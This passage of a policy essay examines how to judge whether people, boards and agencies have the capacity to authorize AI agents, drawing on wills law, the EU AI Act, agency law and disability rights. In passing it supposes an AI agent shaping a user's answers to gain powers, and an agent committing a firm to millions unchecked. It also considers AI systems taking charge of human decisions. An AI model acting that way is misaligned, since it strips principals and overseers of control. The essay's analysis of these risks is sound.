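For AI agents, the same idea would rule out the vendor, its employees and anyone who earns a commission on the sale. It should also rule out another AI model from the same vendor, because that relationship is similar to being a relative.

The certificate also means that nobody has to choose whom to question. Every donor needs one, whether she is a healthy 35-year-old or a 90-year-old with memory problems, so asking for it doesn't imply that anyone doubts her. Requiring a certificate for certain authorizations, whoever makes them, would be fairer than letting a vendor or a bank clerk decide who seems confused, and would fit better with the legal presumption that adults have capacity.

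A friend of 20 years can usually tell if the principal isn't acting like herself, but may know less about AI agents than she does, which is the main weakness of having a friend judge. A friend who wrongly thinks that the bank refunds every mistaken payment will readily certify that the principal understands the risk. The friend would need a plain list of facts and some questions to ask, both written by someone other than the vendor. A principal can also choose a friend who will sign anything, which is already a risk with powers of attorney.

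English solicitors have a stricter practice for wills, which judges call the "golden rule". Mr Justice Templeman set it out in the 1970s. A doctor should witness or approve the will of an elderly or seriously ill client, however straightforward it looks, after confirming that the client has capacity and recording the examination. This is good practice but not a condition of validity, and a court can still reject a will that a doctor approved.

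The doctor's record matters because the person who made the will is dead by the time the family disputes it. A principal is usually still alive when her agent goes wrong, but she may not remember what she understood a year earlier, or her condition may have worsened since. A ten-minute recording from the day she signed would be better evidence than anything she or the vendor says afterwards.

A solicitor who follows the golden rule is in a similar position to a vendor, since he earns his fee only if the client makes the will. He still has good reason to bring in an outsider who might stop the will, because one that fails in court hurts his reputation and may lead to a claim against him. Vendors have less reason to do the same as long as the customer usually bears the loss.

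However, doctors often miss incapacity. A review by Laura Sessums and colleagues, reported in Physician's Weekly, found that physicians recognized it in only 42% of the patients who had it, although they were usually right when they did diagnose it. A family doctor relying on a quick conversation would therefore miss more than half of the people the check is meant to find. The review favored a structured interview called the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, which is free and takes less than 30 minutes. It is built around the medical decision at hand, so somebody would have to write a version for decisions about authorizing AI agents.

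### Organizations that choose their own overseers

A friend's certificate is no use when the principal is an organization, such as a benefits agency. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires "deployers", the organizations that use a high-risk AI system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. These duties don't apply yet because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

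"Competence" in Article 26 means skill at the job, a much higher standard than decision-making capacity. But the organization that wants the system also decides who is skilled enough to oversee it. An agency that has bought an agent to clear a backlog of 200,000 claims has a reason to appoint someone who won't slow the agent down. A regulator can investigate later, but by then claimants may have gone months without money.

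The article also concerns the people who oversee the system, who may not be the people who authorized it. A deputy director could sign the contract without understanding what the agent does, while the agency complies by training three caseworkers to monitor it. If those caseworkers can't stop the agent, their skill does little to make up for the deputy director's ignorance. The requirement of "authority" should help, provided someone outside the agency checks that the caseworkers have it.

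An outside auditor could easily make the check more independent. The auditor would slip 50 wrongly refused claims into the caseworkers' queue, count how many they caught, and ask the deputy director to explain who loses money when the agent is wrong. In a company, directors with no stake in the project could question the executive who wants to authorize a purchasing agent. The directors may also want the savings, which makes them less independent than an auditor, but their bonuses don't depend on the launch.

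### Which authorizations could bear an independent check

The possible assessors of private users differ roughly as follows. The costs are guesses.

| Assessor | Cost per check | Reach | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, with an automated quiz | A few cents | Every customer, at setup | Poor, because it loses a sale when someone fails |
| The AI agent itself | Almost nothing | Every principal, for as long as she uses it | Poor, because it shapes the answers and gains the powers |
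| A friend as certificate provider | An hour of the friend's time | Anyone with a suitable friend | Good, if the friend has no stake |
| A professional with a structured interview | About $100 | Limited by the number of professionals | Good, if the fee is the same whatever the result |

Professionals couldn't assess everybody. If ten million people wanted an agent and each interview took half an hour, the interviews would take five million hours, or a year's work for 3,125 full-time assessors at 1,600 hours each. Most of that time would be spent confirming that ordinary adults can let software sort their email. If professionals assessed only customers who wanted to hand over something substantial, and these were one in 50, the work would shrink to 100,000 hours, or about 63 full-time assessors, which an industry of this size could manage.

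An independent check makes sense for a few large authorizations by private users, such as letting an agent control someone's life savings, sell a home, or operate without a spending cap that protected either. A $100 fee is small compared with £180,000 in savings but far too much for an agent that books a $200 hotel room. For the many uses in between, such as paying household bills up to a monthly limit, a vendor's quiz with questions written by an outsider is probably good enough.

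The vendor shouldn't pay the assessor directly, because it might stop hiring an assessor who fails too many customers. A regulator could instead collect a levy from all vendors and assign assessors at random. People without a suitable friend would also need this arrangement, and they may rely on an agent most.

Companies and public bodies can afford much more. A firm that gives an agent a $50 million purchasing budget can easily pay an outsider $20,000 to question the executive in charge and test the people who will monitor the agent. A benefits agency has even less excuse to skip the check, because its claimants can't switch to another agency.

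## What should happen when a principal lacks capacity

When a patient fails a capacity assessment, a surrogate takes over because someone has to accept or refuse treatment. Most authorizations of AI agents can wait. If the retiree who calls her agent "a lovely boy" can't validly give it control of all her accounts, they will still work as before, and perhaps no one needs to make the decision for her.

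Her bank therefore has more choices than a surgeon. It can refuse the authorization and let her keep running her own affairs, or it can offer the agent a narrower or shorter mandate. Someone can also help her decide, or another person can authorize the agent in her place. Only the last of these outcomes resembles what happens in a hospital.

### Refusal and narrower mandates

Refusal does little harm when a person can manage without the agent, as the retiree can if she leaves her savings in an ordinary account, but it is a poor outcome for the man with dementia who has stopped opening his bills. Den Hartogh (2015) points out in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that if a patient found incompetent to refuse a treatment changes his mind and agrees, the doctors still need a representative's consent. By the same reasoning, neither a "no" nor a "yes" from the man is enough to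 decide whether an agent should pay his bills, and someone has to consider what will happen to his heating if they go unpaid.

A narrower mandate is often better than refusal, since a person who can't authorize a broad mandate may be able to authorize a limited one. Den Hartogh also helps explain why offering one is fair. A person with imperfect judgment may be free to choose among A, B and C, even if A is clearly best for her, without also being free to choose D, which would hurt her much more. The bank could offer the retiree an agent that pays only companies she already pays, up to £200 a month, for three months. This agent couldn't send her savings to the wrong person, so she would no longer need to remember that risk, which she kept forgetting.

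### Deciding with support

In supported decision-making, a person chooses people she trusts to explain her options, help her compare them and, if necessary, communicate her answer, but she makes the decision herself. Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down syndrome, was under a guardianship that, by her account, forced her to live in a group home and cut her off from her friends. In 2013 she won the right to make her own decisions with support, and she moved in with friends.

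*General comment No. 1 (2014)*, from the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, defines support broadly enough to include a friend's advice and a bank's duty to give information in an understandable format. The person must be able to refuse a supporter or change supporters at any time. Outsiders also need a way to challenge a supporter who isn't following the person's wishes.

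With an AI agent, the support has to last as long as the authorization. The retiree's son could sit with her during setup, remind her that the agent is a program while she makes her choices, and then review its payments with her once a month. If she can use that fact in deciding when he reminds her of it, she can make the decision with help, and English law should let her. If he tells her which button to press, he has made the decision himself and should be called a surrogate.

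### Letting someone else authorize the agent

In England, the surrogate for a financial decision would usually be an attorney the retiree appointed earlier or a deputy appointed by the Court of Protection. The surrogate must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work just as well.

A surrogate may not be free to appoint an AI agent. Under agency law, someone who holds delegated authority generally can't let someone else exercise that discretion without permission. A son with power of attorney for his mother could presumably use software to pay bills he has approved, but letting an AI agent choose her investments is much closer to appointing another person to act for her.

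The son can also help only with failures that come from his mother. He can remember for her that payments are final, but he can't predict the behavior of an agent that its own vendor doesn't understand. A surrogate should therefore be the last resort for most private users, though the man with the unopened bills may need one straight away if he has nobody to support him.

### Boards and public bodies

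When an executive lacks capacity, another manager or the board can make the decision without going to court, because the authority belongs to the firm. A benefits agency can go further and require approval at a public meeting, where claimants can object.

An official who fails the test may not have to step aside. The Committee recommends that people with disabilities be able to perform all public functions with support, so an official with a failing memory might decide with help from a technical adviser. But she has a weaker claim than the retiree to keep making the decision, because the money belongs to other people.

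Passing the decision to a board helps only if the board can do what the executive couldn't. Suppose a firm's head of technology knows that its purchasing agent can sign any contract worth up to £50,000 a year. The chief buyer knows that 30 contracts, each worth about £40,000 a year, come up for renewal in March, and the lawyer knows that renewals run for three years. The agent could therefore commit the firm to £3.6 million in a month without a human signature. None of the three directors has seen that total, though each would pass a test on their own part.

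The board holds the relevant facts, but appreciation also requires someone to work out what they imply for the firm, and nobody has. If a director asks the right questions and works this out, the board appreciates the risk because she does.

A group can arguably respond to a danger none of its members has noticed. If the firm's software freezes the agent once its commitments reach £500,000, the firm is protected even though no director worked out the £3.6 million. This is a good safeguard, and perhaps a kind of collective appreciation, but it covers only the sort of loss that somebody thought of when writing the rule. A board should therefore name one director who can explain the whole arrangement to the others and answer questions about it.

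A group can also approve something that most of its members think it should reject. Suppose three directors agree to authorize an agent only if it is both secure and cheaper than human buyers. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is only secure, and the third thinks it is only cheaper. A vote on the authorization itself fails two to one, but if they vote on each condition separately, both pass two to one and the board authorizes the agent. Theorists of group decisions call this the discursive dilemma. The board can avoid it by voting on the authorization as a whole.

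### When capacity is lost later

A principal may also lose capacity after the agent has started work. CLIC's *Agency*, a guide to Hong Kong law, explains that this automatically ends an ordinary agent's authority at common law. The leading case is the English decision *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), in which solicitors continued a lawsuit without knowing that their client had been certified as of unsound mind. The court made the solicitors pay the other side's costs.

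The legal scholar Meiklejohn explains in the *Indiana Law Journal* that the rule exists because a principal must be able to understand what the agent does and approve or disapprove of it. Even so, courts have upheld the acts of incapable people's agents in many cases.

The law has also softened the rule. An enduring power of attorney is designed to survive incapacity. Under *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a principal who has presented someone as his agent may still be bound by the agent's dealings with people who don't know about his incapacity. According to *Diminished Client Capacity*, an influential 1958 American restatement of agency law treated incapacity like death, which voided whatever the agent did afterward, even if nobody knew. The Virginia Code now protects agents and others who act in good faith without actual knowledge of the incapacity, and Washington State has adopted a similar rule.

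Incapacity hardly arises when the principal is a company. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* limits the rule on loss of capacity to an "individual principal". A company's agent generally loses authority only when the company ceases to exist, starts to wind up or has its powers suspended. If a finance director becomes manic a week after authorizing a payment agent, the firm's authorization stands until somebody withdraws it.

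Ending authority automatically works badly when the principal's capacity comes and goes. Ms. Blankley suffered brain damage during surgery, regained capacity, and in 2005 hired solicitors under a conditional fee agreement. By February 2007 she had lost capacity again. Her claim settled for £2.6 million, leaving a dispute about roughly £185,000 in costs for work done after the court appointed someone to act for her (UK Human Rights Blog, *Loss of capacity does not automatically terminate solicitor’s retainer*, 2014).

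The Court of Appeal held in *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2015) that the solicitors' contract with their client had survived the client's loss of capacity. It reasoned that the parties must have foreseen another period of incapacity, which caused only a short delay until a deputy could give instructions. According to Mental Health Law Online, the High Court had held that the solicitors' loss of authority didn't automatically end their contract.

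An AI subscription could work similarly. When the retiree loses capacity, her agent might lose its authority to move money, while the subscription continues until an attorney or deputy gives new instructions. If the agent's authority instead lapsed every evening when she became confused and returned every morning, suppliers couldn't tell whether an order placed at 6 p.m. was valid. While she is well, she could name someone for the agent to contact for instructions once she can no longer give them.

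### What "unaware" could mean for software

*Yonge* concerns a principal who had capacity and lost it. The legal scholar Watts argues that even someone who already lacks capacity can confer authority on an agent who is reasonably unaware of the incapacity. A human agent who has met a client twice may easily be unaware. Reasonable unawareness is harder to claim for an AI agent that has six months of messages in which its user asks several times a week where her money is.

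Watts's argument doesn't apply directly, because the law doesn't treat software as an agent. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that an agent must agree to act under the principal's control and be able to face penalties for misbehaving. Software meets neither requirement. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, add that the model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what the software does, so nobody clearly fills the agent's role. A court would have to decide whose awareness counts.

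If only a human employee's knowledge counts as the vendor's, the vendor will almost never be aware that a customer is confused, since nobody reads a million customers' messages. A rule based on actual knowledge would then reward vendors for not looking. If everything on the vendor's servers counts, the vendor counts as aware of every customer's confusion, and it might cut off anyone who repeats a question.

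A better standard would cover both what the system has flagged and what a reasonable check would have flagged, given the agent's powers. An agent that controls a user's life savings should be able to detect that the user has started paying bills twice, while one that sorts email needn't check for such signs. The duty should fall on whichever company keeps the messages, which may not be the one that trained the model. When a flag appears, the agent could hold large or unusual payments and alert the person its user has named, but it shouldn't shut down.

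Courts might instead treat the agent as a tool and its purchases as the user's own. In English law, a contract generally binds a person who lacked capacity unless the other side knew, or ought to have known, of it. A roofer who talks to the retiree on her doorstep may notice that she is confused. If her agent sends him a clear, polite email, he cannot notice, and she loses a protection she would have had in person. That is a good reason to expect more of the agent's vendor, which has evidence that the roofer lacks.

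### The objection from disability rights

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and make choices that the law recognizes. The UN committee that monitors the convention distinguishes it from mental capacity, which is a person's decision-making skills. The committee holds that a lack of these skills never justifies taking legal capacity away.

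This rules out judging people's capacity by a diagnosis, by the wisdom of their choices, or by functional tests, including the four-ability test. The Committee objects that assessors apply functional tests discriminatorily to people with disabilities and presume they can measure the inner workings of the mind accurately. The poor agreement among psychiatrists gives the second objection some force. The Committee wants people to have support in making decisions instead of surrogates who act in their best interests. Where nobody can establish what a person wants, it wants decisions to follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Its general comments guide governments but don't bind them, and England still uses a functional test.

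Testing everyone who makes a large authorization would partly answer the charge of discrimination. But the Committee also counts discriminatory effects as discrimination, and people with cognitive disabilities would fail more often. They may also have the most to gain from an agent. A man who can't follow a gas bill but can tell an agent to pay it would lose that support if he failed the test.

The main reply is that some people need protection from exploitation. Suppose a caller persuades a woman with a learning disability to let his AI agent manage her account, and she insists that she wants this. The Committee calls for safeguards against undue influence, which it associates with fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation, and those safeguards could stop the caller.

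They wouldn't help the retiree, whom nobody has deceived. She wants her savings to be safe and also wants to hand them to the "lovely boy", so her preferences conflict. A supporter who gives priority to safe savings would refuse the authorization for her, much as a surrogate would. The Committee could answer that the supporter at least asks what she wants, instead of what is good for her, and that she has a right to make mistakes. That right is easier to defend when she can recover from the mistake than when she could lose her home.

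The disability-rights objection is strongest against surrogates and weakest against limits that apply to every customer, such as a spending cap on all new agents for the first month. Those limits don't require anyone to assess a customer's capacity, so they should be tried first. But limits and support can't protect everyone, and abolishing surrogates would leave a few people unprotected.

### If nearly everyone is found incapable

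All these outcomes depend on incapacity being fairly unusual. A test that most ordinary adults fail is probably a bad test, but if society adopted one for powerful AI agents, the retiree's son would fail it too, and so would the deputy and the judge who appointed the deputy. The decision would pass between people with the same limits until one of them made it despite having failed the test.

The authority to decide could also pass to an AI system that can judge the agent. But somebody would have to authorize that system, and people who can't judge the agent presumably can't judge the system either. Either the system takes charge without valid human authorization, or the people who authorized it had capacity after all.

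Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Wikler's observation that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on a farm but become incompetent in a city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. Wikler asks whether people with enhanced intelligence could similarly take away everyone else's rights for humanitarian reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes." Hanson asks paternalists whether they would accept having such people run their own lives. If AI systems replace the enhanced people, Wikler's argument seems to justify putting software in charge of ordinary adults for their own good.

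*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent ones but doesn't let enhanced people restrict normal ones. On this view, ordinary adults don't become incompetent just because something more intelligent exists. *Epistocratic Paternalism* argues that knowing better isn't enough to justify taking charge of someone, but that doing so may be justified if that person's competence is low enough and the one taking charge would do enough better. A superhuman system might meet that condition one day. People would still need evidence that it would use its ability for their benefit, and the pension fund's chair couldn't get that evidence even for one fund.

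The regress can stop earlier if people can choose an adviser whose reasoning they can't fully follow, as patients do when they appoint a proxy. The retiree's son might validly rely on an AI assessor that independent auditors have tested and that he can dismiss. If no such assessor exists, another remedy may be to make the decision easier. Wikler's farm workers stopped being competent when they moved to the city, although their abilities hadn't changed, so changing their surroundings could make them competent again. A legislature could likewise require agents sold to the public to have powers narrow enough for an ordinary adult to judge.
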